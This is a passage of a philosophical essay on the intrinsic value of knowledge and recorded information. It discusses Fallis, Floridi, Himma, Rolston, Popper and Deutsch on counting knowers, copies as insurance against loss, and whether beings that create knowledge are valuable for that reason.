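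Fallis points out that the choice between total and average knowledge matters only when we compare different numbers of people. Copying a person changes that number. If Ana were alone in the world and then copied, the total would double while the average stayed the same. Using the average has an awkward consequence, much like the one Talbot found within a single mind. A newcomer who knows something, but less than everyone else, lowers the average even though nobody has lost any knowledge.

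Anyone who adds up knowledge over populations of different sizes should give suspended judgment a score of 0. Suppose instead that a true belief scores 1, suspended judgment ½ and a false belief 0. The weights are still equal, and for a fixed group the ranking of outcomes is the same as before. But now the birth of a baby who has never heard of the theorem raises the total by ½, even though nobody knows anything new.

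Even for a fixed group, Fallis is not convinced that the average is the right measure. He imagines three people and gives each a number for how much they know:

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person | Total | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 3 | 16 | 3 |

A seems clearly better than B, because one person knows more and nobody knows less. Comparing B with C is harder. On the usual account, strong copyright laws encourage people to create new work but restrict access to it, so they might lead to C, while weak laws might lead to B. C has the higher total, but someone who gives priority to the least informed, as John Rawls's theory of justice gives priority to the worst off, would choose B.

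A third approach is to ask who needs to know. Goldman considers the crew of a ship, where it matters more that each sailor knows what his job requires than that the average sailor knows a lot. On this approach, C is better than B if the second person is the navigator. Fallis observes that someone who cares only about knowledge can defend the total, whereas the other two approaches bring in concerns about justice or usefulness. But he doubts that this settles the matter. A captain who wants each sailor to know what he needs has to choose between one sailor's knowledge and another's, which doesn't mean she values ignorance.

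Fallis asks which outcomes are better from the standpoint of knowledge, including cases where knowledge is a proxy for the good it leads to. The ship example matters less if we are asking only about intrinsic value. A well-informed navigator is good because she keeps the ship off the rocks, which is no reason to think her knowledge is better in itself than the cook's.

### Counting knowers and counting truths

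The total counts Ana's theorem once for Ana and again for the student. Fallis questions this double counting. When two people know the same fact, there are two tokens of knowledge but only one type, and he thinks it is clearly better for one person to know several facts than for several people to know the same one. For example, he ranks Andrew Wiles's discovery of the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem far above someone else's study of a known proof of the Prime Number Theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are. Perhaps, then, we should count each known truth once, however many people know it.

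The two ways of counting give different answers about how Ana's student should spend her afternoon. Assume that all the results are equally worth knowing:

| What happens | Total over people | Distinct truths that somebody knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only Ana knows her theorem | 1 | 1 |
| Ana teaches the theorem to the student | 2 | 1 |
| The student proves a new result instead | 2 | 2 |
| The student proves a new result, and each teaches the other | 4 | 2 |

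If Ana teaches a thousand students a truth only she knew, the number of people who know it rises to 1,001, while the number of distinct truths known remains 1. Anyone who counts only distinct truths can still say that the lesson was useful and good for the students, but they deny that it makes the world better in itself by increasing the amount of knowledge.

Both ways of counting have results that are hard to accept. Imagine a thousand people and a thousand important truths. In one world each person knows just one truth, a different one for each person, and in another everybody knows all of them. Both worlds contain 1,000 distinct truths, so neither is better by that count, though people in the second understand the universe far more fully. Adding up the number of truths each person knows implies that it is better for 1,001 people to know the same theorem and nothing else than for 1,000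 people to know a different theorem each.

Fallis's comparison with Wiles is less decisive than it looks. Other people could learn Wiles's proof once he had found it, so some of its value was instrumental. Wiles also discovered his proof, whereas the other mathematician only learned one, and discovery may be valuable as an achievement. A fairer test would compare two discoveries that nobody else ever hears of. In the first, the student proves a new theorem. In the second, she works just as hard and understands her theorem just as well, but, unknown to her, a stranger proved it a century ago. It is much less obvious that the second discovery is worth less, and if it is, the only reason can be that somebody else already knew the theorem.

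Counting distinct truths also casts doubt on the principle that made A seem better than B. Suppose that in A the second person knows everything the first and third know, while in B all three know completely different things. People in A then know 10 distinct things and people in B know 15, so B might be better even though everyone in A knows at least as much. Fallis therefore suggests a more cautious principle. An outcome is better if everybody knows at least as much, people together know at least as many distinct things, and either somebody knows more or the number of distinct things is greater. Ana's lesson is an improvement by this principle, because the student knows more and nobody has forgotten anything. Someone who counts only distinct truths must therefore reject this principle.

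A compromise is to say that each new knower adds less value than the one before. If each adds half as much, Ana's lesson raises the value from 1 to 1.5, while a new result would raise it to 2. Talbot's objection to diminishing value doesn't apply here. In his cases, adding one credence reduces what all the others contribute, so a good addition can lower the total. Here, the discount depends only on how many people know the same thing, and adding a knower always raises the total. This makes the compromise coherent, but doesn't explain why the second person's knowledge should count for less, when she may understand the theorem as well as Ana does.

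Anyone who counts distinct truths must also decide whether to count only those that someone knows. Fallis mentions, as one possibility, counting what Karl Popper called objective knowledge, which can exist in a library as well as in a mind. The theorem would then still count after everyone who understood it had died, as long as a copy of the proof survived.

### Mistakes and forgetting

Teaching spreads errors as well as truths. Suppose Ana lectures to ten students who had no opinion about the theorem. Seven understand her, and three come away with the same false belief about what she proved. If a false belief is as bad as a true one is good, the lecture adds 7 − 3 = 4 to the total. If it is three times as bad, the result is 7 − 9 = −2, and it would have been better not to give the lecture.

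Philosophers disagree about how to weigh believing truths against avoiding errors. Fallis says that Descartes and Hume thought avoiding errors was more important, while William James seems to have thought believing truths was. Others, including Isaac Levi and Philip Kitcher, deny that there is a single correct weighting, because they think it depends on what is at stake. On their view, it is probably more important to avoid mistakes about medicine than about sport. If they are right, we have to decide what a community's knowledge is for before we can work out how much it has, which makes it harder to say how much that knowledge is worth in itself.

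Errors are especially a problem for someone who counts each distinct truth and each distinct falsehood only once. The seven students who understand add nothing, since Ana already knew the theorem, while the three who misunderstand add a falsehood that nobody had believed before. So the lecture makes things worse, and would do so even if ten thousand students had understood and only one had not. On this view, teaching what somebody already knows can at best do no harm, unless it corrects an error or leads to something new.

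People also know things for different lengths of time. Fallis compares two histories of how much one person knows at three successive times. The amounts are 0, 3 and 3 in the first history, and 0, 0 and 5 in the second. Adding them up gives 6 for the first and 5 for the second. But if the first history has her knowing the same three things at the second and third times, and we count each truth only once, it scores 3 and the second history is better. The choice between counting tokens and counting types therefore arises even for a single person, because continuing to know something is in a way repeating it.

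Goldman thinks it better to acquire true beliefs sooner, but Fallis notes that this doesn't settle which of the two histories is better. We might give more weight to the times when the knowledge is needed, or discount later knowledge as economists discount future goods, though Fallis doubts that we should discount what is good in itself. Suppose we count each truth once, whenever somebody knows it. If humanity knew all of physics for one afternoon and then forgot it forever, the count would be the same as if we had remembered it, yet most people who value knowledge would think something had been lost. They could instead count each truth once at each time somebody knows it, but they would then need to explain why repetition across time counts when repetition across people doesn't.

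### What we want more of

Even if something is good, more of it may not be better. Ronald Dworkin draws this kind of distinction in *Life's Dominion* (1993), a book about abortion and euthanasia. Rakowski reports in *The Sanctity of Human Life* (1994) that Dworkin considers some things, including knowledge, incrementally valuable, since each addition to human knowledge makes the whole more valuable. He considers other things sacred, meaning that they are valuable because they exist, and so only once they do. Dworkin did not wish that Tintoretto had painted more pictures, but he would have been appalled if someone had deliberately destroyed one. He presents such attitudes to art and nature as ones many people share, and does not set out to defend them.

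The meaning of "an addition to human knowledge" is not obvious. When the student learns Ana's theorem, she adds to her own knowledge, but we would not ordinarily say that she adds to human knowledge, because humanity already had the theorem. If Dworkin meant the phrase in this ordinary sense, his view fits better with counting truths than with counting knowers. But this is slight evidence, because his subject was the value of life and Rakowski's summary doesn't suggest that he was thinking about repetition.

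Dworkin says that people tend to treat animal species as sacred, but not individual animals. If knowledge is similar, the death of one of a thousand mathematicians who understand a theorem would not be the loss of something sacred, but the death of the last one would be. A second person's knowledge of the theorem would be valuable only as insurance against losing it. This seems plausible for a theorem that somebody already knows, but less so for theorems that nobody has proved yet, because many people who value mathematics want there to be more of it, not just to preserve what there is.

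*Life's Dominion* needs the distinction for another reason. If human life were incrementally valuable, it would seem that people should have as many children as they could. *Intrinsic Value and Investment* (1999) argues that Dworkin can't keep the two kinds of value apart, and traces the problem to the idea that things have intrinsic value independently of our attitudes to them. If a Tintoretto is valuable because of its own qualities, another painting just as good would be valuable for the same reason, and adding it would make the world better.

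We could instead base the distinction on what people want, and call a thing incrementally valuable if we always want more of it. *Intrinsic Value and Investment* raises two difficulties. People want different things, so the same thing could be sacred for one person and incrementally valuable for another. And there may be nothing we always want more of, in which case everything with intrinsic value would be sacred. Knowledge illustrates the second difficulty. Someone can want as many new theorems as possible, and want enough people to understand each one, but not want another fact about sand.

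## Does recorded information have value when nobody knows it, and what does copying it add?

If only somebody knowing something can be valuable for its own sake, Ana's notebook has no such value. Several thinkers disagree, or at least hold that knowledge can exist without a knower. Luciano Floridi makes the broadest claim, that everything that exists has some value.

### Everything as an information object

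Floridi, in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* (2002), argues that everything has at least a little value simply as an "information object". He takes the term from object-oriented programming, where a programmer packages the data about a thing with the rules for how it behaves. A pawn in chess, for example, consists of its colour, its position on the board and the rules for how it moves and captures. If the wooden pawn goes missing, the players can keep playing with a cork on its square. Floridi thinks anything can be described this way, including a person, a statue or a database, though he doesn't think people are only information objects.

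His main argument concerns Mary, a human born irreversibly brain-dead. Kant held that only free and rational agents have the kind of worth that demands respect. Mary could never be such an agent, yet most people think it would be wrong to do whatever one likes with her body. Floridi concludes that she must deserve respect because of some more basic feature. Being alive is not basic enough, because a corpse deserves some respect too. In the *Iliad*, for example, Apollo condemns Achilles for mistreating Hector's body. Floridi sees no good reason to stop at any feature that only some things have, so he arrives at the one that everything shares.

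A second argument adapts one by the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor. Taylor held that living things have intrinsic value because they can be better or worse off and it is good that they flourish. Floridi objects that this leaves out the two giant Buddha statues at Bamiyan in Afghanistan, and also God, if God exists. He replaces benefit and harm with the more general ideas of enhancement and damage:

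1. A thing has intrinsic value if it can be enhanced or damaged and it is good that it exists as the thing it is.
2. Everything that exists can be enhanced or damaged.
3. It is good that each thing exists as the thing it is.
4. So everything that exists has some intrinsic value and deserves some respect.

Floridi holds that people ought not to cause the destruction, pollution or depletion of information objects, and ought to prevent it. He calls this "entropy", though the word means something different in physics. On his theory, only actions and processes can be evil, in so far as they damage or destroy things. The value he assigns to information objects as such is minimal, and other considerations can override it. For example, a customer's profile in a database deserves a little careful attention, while a human being deserves absolute respect.

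### Can anyone destroy an information object?

In *There's something about Mary* (2004), Himma rejects both arguments. He points out that Floridi gives no independent reason to accept that each thing's existence is good. Anyone who doubts that an unread file has value will doubt this premise for the same reason.

Himma also finds other explanations of why Mary deserves respect. A follower of Kant could say that we owe respect to the body of anyone who once had the capacity for reason, or who would have developed it in normal circumstances. A religious person could say that God made her. Floridi's explanation doesn't fit how people behave, since they treat a stillborn baby with more reverence than a miscarried fetus, and a corpse with more than a rock, though all of these are equally information objects. Floridi can explain the differences by appealing to other features, such as life or rationality,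 but then someone who rejects his theory can appeal to them too. A person who learned that respecting Mary's corpse meant respecting nuclear weapons and heaps of garbage might reasonably decide to respect none of them.

Another of Himma's objections bears on copying. He takes an information object to be a set of propositions that describes a thing. Sets and propositions are abstract, like the number 2, and nobody can create or destroy them. Burning Ana's notebook would destroy paper and make the proof harder to find, but the propositions describing the notebook would be unaffected. Floridi's rules against destruction would therefore forbid something impossible. They would also protect things that never existed. If Jane Roe died childless, a set of propositions still describes the son she might have had, so he would deserve respect too.

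*Information Ethics* (Floridi, 2008) answers another critic, Bernd Carsten Stahl, by denying that an informational entity is a description of something. This would also answer Himma's objection, because a fire can destroy the information object if that object is the database itself. But Himma had already considered a similar reading, that physical things deserve respect because they have an informational nature, and had replied that it doesn't match Floridi's own definition. He also thought that if everything deserves respect, material existence is a more plausible reason than having a description. Floridi's answer keeps his rules from being empty, but it turns his theory into a claim about existing things in general, which depends almost entirely on the premise that existence is good.

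Floridi defends that premise mainly by shifting the burden of proof. Brey (2008) had objected that we need good reasons to start valuing more things for their own sake. Floridi replies that such caution makes sense before we start hating something, but not before we start loving it. He would treat each thing as valuable by default, until it is "proven guilty". This is attractive as advice about character, but respecting things takes time and space. An archivist who keeps every file has less of both for the files people need. The lack of an argument against a thing's value is also not a reason to believe it has value.

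Brey also complains that the theory puts a human being on a level with a vat of toxic waste. Floridi replies that things can all have some value without having the same amount, just as physical objects all take up space without being the same size. He doesn't explain how to measure the differences. *The value added of organized information* (2015) suggests distinguishing levels of organization, from matter through life and minds to society and cultural heritage. On a scale like that, Ana's notebook might be worth more than a blank one.

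In *Ethics for things*, Alison Adam defends Floridi's inclusion of things using theories that give non-human objects a place in moral and social life, including Daniel Dennett's idea of treating something as if it had intentions. However, a notebook can be important in people's lives without being good in itself, and explaining that importance does little to show whether a notebook nobody will open again has value.

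People want some information for its own sake, and Himma thinks this is a more intuitive case for its value than any Floridi gives. But he argues that it shows, at most, that having the information is good for beings like us. People also want happiness for its own sake, and nobody thinks we have obligations to happiness itself. So even this argument does not show that a proof nobody will ever read has value.

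### What genes contain

Holmes Rolston, another environmental philosopher, has a narrower reason for valuing content that nobody knows. Many Antarctic fish have genes for proteins that keep their blood from freezing by stopping ice crystals from growing, though no fish knows this. In *Environmental Ethics* (1988), Rolston treats such genetic information as an achievement. Species acquired it over a very long history of trial and error. Organisms use it to stay alive and defend the form of life it makes possible, and they pass it on to their offspring. He thinks an organism that does this values its own life, even if it isn't conscious.

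*Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) surveys theories that attribute intrinsic value to things other than humans. Some start from what people or other subjects value. Others hold that certain objects have value whatever anyone thinks of them, and the survey sorts these by object: life, wellbeing, species, ecosystems, diversity, aesthetic quality and everything. Information has no category of its own. Floridi's theory seems to belong under "everything", whereas Rolston's belongs under life and species. Owe and colleagues report that Rolston ascribes conation, an inborn tendency to continue and flourish, to both organisms and species. His reason for valuing genetic information therefore depends on the living things that carry it, and it doesn't extend to Ana's notebook, which does nothing to preserve itself.

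Even for genes, the argument needs a premise about value. A malaria parasite uses and passes on its genetic information as effectively as a fish does. Rolston can say that the parasite's life has some value but that the harm it does outweighs this value. But someone could accept his account of how genes work and still deny that an organism's success in passing them on is good in itself.

Rolston's view has consequences for copying because genes are copied all the time. When a bacterium divides, it becomes two organisms with almost identical genes. If each organism has value because it pursues its own good, the division has created a second valuable thing, but if the value belongs to the species, the division has changed almost nothing. According to Owe and colleagues, critics of theories based on conation complain that, under these theories, it makes no difference whether an organism is the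 millionth member of its species or the last. Rolston can accommodate the difference because he also values each species as a unique form of life with an irreplaceable history.

The survey mentions proposals to bring back extinct species, which some supporters describe as re-establishing lost value. This suggests they don't think the value lies in the genetic information. If it did, a readable copy of the species' DNA in a freezer would have preserved all the value, leaving none to re-establish.

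### Popper's libraries

In his 1967 lecture *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper defended his idea of objective knowledge by imagining two disasters. The first destroys all our machines and tools, along with everything we have learned, including how to make and use them. But the libraries survive, and so does our ability to learn from books. Popper thinks our world might get going again after much suffering. The second disaster destroys the libraries too, which makes the ability to learn from books useless. In that case, he thinks civilization would not re-emerge for many thousands of years.

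Nobody knows any engineering immediately after either disaster, so the contents of the books must explain why one group recovers so much sooner. Popper considers the objection that a book is only paper with black marks until somebody reads it. He replies with the example of a computer that prints tables of logarithms that nobody ever consults. Each figure is still correct or incorrect, and the tables contain knowledge because someone could understand them.

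Popper's argument is a good one for the claim that recorded knowledge exists independently of knowers and can be enormously useful, but it doesn't address whether such knowledge is good for its own sake. A store of seed would also help the survivors, and would exist whether or not anyone knew about it. Concluding that recorded knowledge has intrinsic value requires a further premise, such as that it is good for true and intelligible content to exist even if nobody will ever use it.

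A third disaster tests this premise better than Popper's two. Suppose humanity dies out and no other reader will ever come. In one version the libraries are intact, and in the other every page is blank. People who find the first version better have some reason to accept the premise. But if they are imagining a visitor who arrives a million years later and starts to read, they may only be valuing what the visitor would learn.

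### Information that keeps itself in existence

The physicists David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto also define knowledge without mentioning a knower, as information that, once it has a physical form in a suitable environment, tends to cause itself to remain in existence. The antifreeze instructions in a fish's genes fit this definition because they cause the fish to make a protein that helps it survive cold water and leave offspring with the same instructions. Ana's proof can also keep itself in existence, because mathematicians who find it correct and useful will reprint it and teach it, while they will throw away a draft with a fatal mistake. A pebble may last longer than the genes or the proof, but it isn't knowledge, because no information in it causes it to last.

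Cells die and paper rots, so information can outlast its carrier only if it is copied into something else, as happens when a fish breeds or a publisher prints a new edition. Someone might conclude that copying knowledge is good because it helps knowledge persist, which knowledge by its nature tends to do.

But the smallpox virus contained very effective information for getting itself copied. When the World Health Organization declared in 1980 that the disease had been eradicated, hardly anyone thought that the world had lost something good in itself. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain can also cause people to keep copying it. The definition describes what some information does, and whether it is good for that information to survive is a separate question. (Deutsch's claims about the importance of people, who create knowledge of this kind, also go beyond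 the definition.)

If it is good for knowledge to persist, that makes a copy valuable only as a means of reducing the risk that the knowledge is lost, not in itself. A thousand printings of a proof contain the same knowledge as one, and if the proof is already certain to survive, another printing doesn't help it persist.

### Copies as insurance

How much a copy reduces the risk of loss is a matter of arithmetic. Say that each record of Ana's proof has a probability of 0.1 of disappearing over the next ten years, and that the losses are independent. The probability that all of *n* records disappear is 0.1ⁿ, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.1ⁿ:

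| Number of records | Chance that at least one survives | Gain from the last record added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 |

More generally, if each record disappears with probability *p*, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *p*ⁿ, and the *n*th record adds *p*ⁿ⁻¹(1 − *p*) to that chance. If the proof's survival is worth 100 and *p* is 0.1, the notebook alone is worth 90 on average, the first photocopy adds 9 and the second adds 0.9. If a photocopy costs 1 to make and store, the first is worth making but the second is not.

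Each instance here is worth a tenth as much as the one before, which fits the diminishing view, but the calculation doesn't involve the intrinsic value of a record. It works equally well for an engineer who only wants to use the theorem and for someone who thinks it good in itself that the proof exists somewhere. Both want at least one record to survive, and both have less reason to make each further copy. So people's feeling that a second copy is worth less than the first isn't evidence that intrinsic value diminishes with repetition.

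The pattern changes if each record has a 0.1 chance of disappearing every year, and a librarian replaces any missing copies once a year from a survivor, if there is one. With a single record, the information has only a 0.9⁵⁰ chance of lasting fifty years, or about 0.005. With two records the chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and with three it is about 0.95. The second record adds more than a hundred times as much to the chance of survival as the first, because the librarian can use either one to replace the other. Nobody would conclude from this that a second copy of a proof has a hundred times the intrinsic value of the original.

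The calculation also depends on the losses being independent. If Ana keeps the photocopy in the same drawer as the notebook, one fire can burn both. If the chance of such a fire over the ten years is 0.05, and other accidents bring each record's total risk back up to 0.1, the chance that at least one of the two records survives is about 0.947, not 0.99. No number of copies in that drawer can raise it above 0.95. She would do better to send the photocopy to another town, though its location makes no obvious difference to its value for its own sake.

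To test whether a duplicate has value in itself, we have to set aside its practical uses. If the notebook were certain to survive and everyone who wanted to read it could do so at once, a photocopy would protect nothing and help nobody. Someone who still thinks the photocopy makes the world slightly better must think that records are good in themselves and that their number matters. Someone who thinks it adds nothing may hold the equal-value view about records, or may think that even the first record is valuable only as a means.

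### A duplicate file on Floridi's theory

Floridi doesn't say what an exact duplicate of a file is worth, so one has to infer it from his principles and examples. On one reading, each duplicate adds some value. Floridi includes a unique identity in his description of an information object, and in object-oriented programming two objects can contain the same data and still be distinct. If everything that exists has some value, a second file does too. His definition of entropy also supports this reading, because it includes a marked reduction in the quantity of information objects. This reading fits the linear view, or the diminishing view if every copy adds some value.

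His examples are less clear. He says it would be "just too silly" to call destroying an old copy of a database a moral crime in itself, and he contrasts this with destroying a unique one. This might mean that only the last copy matters, or that an old copy has some value but too little for its destruction to count as a crime. The database could also have changed since the copy was made, so an old copy may not be an exact duplicate.

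Floridi then imagines a perfect copy of our world in which the unique database survives, while in ours someone destroys it. He says the other world is slightly better because it is "ontologically richer", meaning that it contains more. This shows that he values having the database over not having it, but not whether a second, identical database would make that world richer still. It would if richness depends on how many things there are. If richness depends on how many different things there are, the second database adds nothing, as on the equal-value view. Standard measures of information would support counting only different things, because a short instruction to repeat the first file is enough to describe the second, but Floridi says he is not using "information" in that quantitative sense.

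The first reading fits Floridi's argument better, because he starts from existence and never mentions being different from other things. But it makes copying hard to assess, because a computer usually copies a file onto a disk that already exists. The blank disk was already an information object, and so was each part of it. Copying the file rearranges the disk, so whether it adds objects depends on whether one counts files, disks or magnetic spots. Floridi holds that the right way to describe a thing depends on the purpose of the description, so one can't say how much value a copy adds until one has decided what to count.

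## Are beings and systems that create knowledge valuable because they create it?

Ana worked out the proof recorded in the notebook. Someone who doubts that the notebook is good for its own sake may still think that Ana is, partly because she can discover things. Deutsch defines knowledge without mentioning a knower, but he gives the beings that create it a central place in the universe. His argument is mainly about what such beings can bring about, so it needs further steps to reach a conclusion about their value.

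### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch uses the word "people" for any beings that can create new explanations, whether or not they are human. In Nautilus' *Are We Important to the Universe?* (2013), an interview, he calls this kind of entity "the most important thing in the universe". His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Anything that the laws of nature don't forbid can be done, given the right knowledge.
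2. Almost all possible physical changes can happen only where there is a great deal of knowledge.
3. Only beings that create explanations can create that much knowledge.
4. So almost everything that the universe could become depends on such beings.

The first step comes from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which *Book Review*, a long summary posted on the forum LessWrong in 2021, quotes at length. Suppose the laws of nature allowed some change that no amount of knowledge could bring about. That would be a regularity in nature, and he thinks every regularity has an explanation. The explanation would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so the laws of nature would forbid the change after all.

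Asteroids illustrate the second step. They strike planets everywhere, but inhabitants who understood orbits and rockets could deflect one. For the third step, Deutsch has to explain why evolution can't do as well, since it also creates knowledge, such as the instructions in a fish's antifreeze genes. In *David Deutsch*, a conversation with the investor Naval (2023), he compares the boiling water that bombardier beetles squirt at their enemies with a campfire. The beetles could evolve this ability gradually because cold water already helps a little and warm water helps more. But a half-working campfire is useless, so no species has evolved genes for making one, though many would have benefited. People can think of a campfire without every intermediate version having to help them survive.

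People who aren't scientists also create explanations. In Sana's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch gives the example of a gardener who works out what the garden should be like while working on it. Learning also involves creating explanations, according to Deutsch, who follows Popper in denying that a teacher can transfer knowledge directly to a student. The student has to guess what the teacher means and then correct her guesses. So on his view, the student in case (b) creates an explanation in her own mind, even though Ana had already proved the theorem.

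Deutsch also argues that people are unusually important to anyone trying to explain the universe. Researchers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence keep a bottle of champagne in a fridge to open if they detect an alien civilization. To explain why they do or never do open it, one would have to know whether such civilizations exist and whether we could recognize their signals. Other laboratories keep bottles for other discoveries, so a full explanation of what people do would require understanding everything fundamental, whereas a few laws of physics are enough to explain a star.

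### From importance to value

Neither argument includes a claim that anything is good. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs had enormous effects on later life, but this doesn't make it valuable. The cork is an awkward example for the other argument, because explaining its movement also requires knowledge of distant civilizations, yet nobody thinks champagne corks matter morally. To conclude that people are valuable, Deutsch needs a premise that connects importance with value.

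One possible reason to value beings that create knowledge is that they will use their influence to make things better. In Scientific American's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that all evils are due to lack of knowledge. If he is right, only beings that create knowledge can remove the evils that remain. But this would make them valuable only as means. Their influence also might not be good, since the right knowledge makes plagues possible as well as cures. Deutsch acknowledges this danger, and tells Sana that there is no upper limit to the size of the errors people can make.

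His account of thinking suggests a better premise. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, contrasts a chess program, which can only look for ways to win, with a mind that might decide to play for the most interesting position or to invent another game. Such a mind treats its goals as ideas that it can criticize and replace. He thinks that deliberately creating one that couldn't help playing chess would be as immoral as raising a child who couldn't choose a path in life. We can turn this into an argument:

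1. A being that can create explanations can also create and revise its own goals.
2. It is wrong to make such a being incapable of pursuing any goals except those that others have fixed for it.
3. So there are things that it is wrong to do to any being that can create explanations.

Premise 2 is a moral claim, close to Kant's view of free and rational agents. It doesn't depend on any claim about asteroids or distant civilizations. Crippling a child's mind would be just as wrong if the child would never have affected anything outside one village.

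Deutsch doesn't think moral claims have to follow from facts. In *How are moral assertions connected with the world of facts?*, Deutsch (2002) argues that "you can't get an ought from an is" doesn't imply that morality lies outside reason. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that scientific theories don't follow from observations either. Scientists guess at them and then look for mistakes, and he thinks we should treat moral claims the same way. This is a fair reply to someone who demands proof that creators of knowledge are valuable because they create it, but it means that the claim has to survive criticism.

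### Could knowledge grow at the expense of individuals?

If people matter because knowledge depends on them, losing a great many of them might seem acceptable as long as the rest could carry on. A reader commenting on *Book Review* raised this worry by imagining that half of humanity died, but enough people survived to have children and read the instructions left to them. The reader thought this would be no loss on Deutsch's reasoning alone. Another reader called this a gross misinterpretation, because Deutsch believes in individual rights and rejects utilitarianism. On this second reading of Deutsch, it is wrong to cut off the means of creating knowledge at any level, whether national, institutional or individual.

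The reply is right about what Deutsch believes. In *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), he tells Naval that society should be freer even for people who are going to die the next day, because "they are people and have rights", not because they might have a brilliant idea before then. He also says he has no right to force someone to learn quantum theory, even if learning it would benefit them greatly. *The Beginning of Infinity* criticizes unchanging societies for sacrificing individuals to the supposed good of the whole.

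The argument about influence, by itself, gives individuals little protection. If half of the world's eight billion people died, the other four billion could still learn to deflect asteroids. They would probably make discoveries more slowly, but under this argument only the delay would count as a loss, not the deaths.

Individual rights also don't follow from the importance of correcting errors, at least for the reason Deutsch gives. He suggests to Naval that preserving the means of correcting errors may be the heart of morality, because without them some error will sooner or later destroy us. This is a reason to condemn a dictator who silences every critic, but a weaker reason to condemn the secret murder of a hermit, since everyone else can still correct their mistakes. To condemn the murder on similar grounds, we would have to add that the hermit's ability to correct his own errors matters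 for his sake. Applying the rule to each individual therefore assumes that individuals matter, so it can't explain why they do.

Wanting knowledge to grow can conflict with respecting the people who create it. Suppose a government could get more theorems out of Ana by locking her in an office for life than by leaving her free. Deutsch would doubt this, because he thinks forcing a mind into a single channel makes it less creative. But if it were true, someone who simply wanted as much knowledge as possible would have to approve, while someone who thinks nobody may close off another person's thinking would object, however many theorems were at stake. Philosophers call this the difference between promoting a value and honouring it, and Deutsch's remarks about coercion put him on the side of honouring.

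### The output or the capacity?

Anyone who holds that people are valuable because they create knowledge has to specify whether that value comes from the knowledge they produce or from their ability to produce it, and both answers raise problems.

Naval values people for their output when he calls every human "a lottery ticket on a fundamental breakthrough". A lottery ticket is worthless apart from its prize. Suppose that Ana's theorem is worth 100, that she has a one-in-five chance of proving it today, and that she will never have another good idea. As a lottery ticket, she is worth 20 this morning. If she finds the proof and writes it down, she is worth nothing tonight, although she has just done what was supposed to make her valuable. Deutsch rejects this way of valuing people in his remark about the dying.

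People may also be replaceable before they have finished their work. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, so if either had died in childhood, the world would still have had calculus, perhaps some years later. Each man's contribution was small if measured by what the world would have lacked without him, but the loss would have been great if both had died.

Someone might answer that a creator can be valuable for her own sake because of what she has produced, much like Lincoln's pen. Ana would then keep her value after dinner. This answer avoids treating her as a mere means, but it makes her value depend on luck. If a fever had stopped her from working that morning, she would have been less valuable, though just as able and hard-working. The comparison also suits relics better than people. A museum might display a great mathematician's pen, but we don't think a surgeon should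 treat the mathematician ahead of a patient who has discovered nothing.

If we instead value the capacity to create knowledge, we value everyone who has it, including people who never use it and people who fail whenever they try. Deutsch needs this result because he believes that for hundreds of thousands of years our ancestors could create explanations but used the ability almost entirely to copy their elders, in societies that suppressed any wish to improve on tradition. He says they were "barely people", but he also regards what their societies did to them as terrible oppression, which makes most sense if they had a capacity worth respecting. He tells Sana that even today most human creativity is wasted.

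It is unclear what counts as having the capacity. Ana has it even when she is asleep. A healthy newborn can't do mathematics but may grow into someone who can. Deutsch tells Naval that he could write a program for a creative mind on the computer he already owns, if he knew how. So even his computer could become creative with the right changes. He doesn't regard the computer as a person, because he thinks the creativity would belong to the program, not the machine. It follows that a being must already have the capacity in some organized form, and not just the possibility of acquiring it.

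Capacities usually come in degrees, and if value increases with ability, Newton was worth more than his neighbours. Deutsch thinks the ability to explain is all or nothing. Anyone who has it can in principle understand anything, given enough time and memory, and tools can make up for a shortage of either. One commenter on *Book Review* objects that Newtons and Einsteins appear barely once a century, that less gifted people often can't follow their explanations, and that we can easily conceive of a mind that explains some things and not others. But equal value doesn't require equal ability. John Rawls compared moral equality to being inside a circle, where some points are nearer the centre but all are equally inside. A theory could give equal standing to everyone with a certain minimum capacity, though it would have to justify the minimum.

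Whether a copy adds value can depend on whether we value creators of knowledge for their output or their capacity. The distant Ana in case (c) adds no new theorem to the universe, so she contributes nothing if only new output counts. But she has the same capacity as Ana, so someone who values Ana for that capacity has the same reason to value the distant Ana.

### The exercise of a capacity

Perfectionists, who think that a good life develops and uses certain central human abilities, offer a third answer. They hold that the activity of thinking is good in itself, not only the theorem it leads to or the talent that makes it possible. Hurka defends a theory of this kind in *Perfectionism* (1993), where the central abilities include reasoning about the world and about what to do.

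Gwen Bradford uses a similar idea in *Achievement* (2015) to explain why difficult projects are worthwhile. She defines an achievement as a difficult process through which a person brings about some result competently and not by luck. A process is difficult if it takes enough effort. Effort exercises the will, and acting competently exercises reason, because it requires some understanding of what one is doing. Bradford thinks that exercising both is good in itself, so an achievement can be valuable even if its product isn't, as when someone climbs a mountain and comes straight back down.

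This explains why Ana isn't just a means to her theorem. If a stranger had handed her the proof, the world would have had the same theorem, but she would not have discovered it. A perfectionist can also find some value in failed attempts. In 1993, after seven years of work, Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof had a serious gap, which he repaired the following year with Richard Taylor's help. If he had never repaired it, he would not have achieved his goal, but he would have exercised the same abilities for the same seven years. A perfectionist can say that those years would still have had much of their value.

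The value of effortless discoveries is harder for Bradford to explain. Suppose Ana's sister glances at the problem and sees the answer. She produces the same theorem and perhaps shows greater ability, but she makes hardly any effort, so on Bradford's account she achieves less than Ana or nothing at all. Someone who thinks the sister's insight is at least as good as Ana's long afternoon of work will conclude that the use of reason matters more than the effort.

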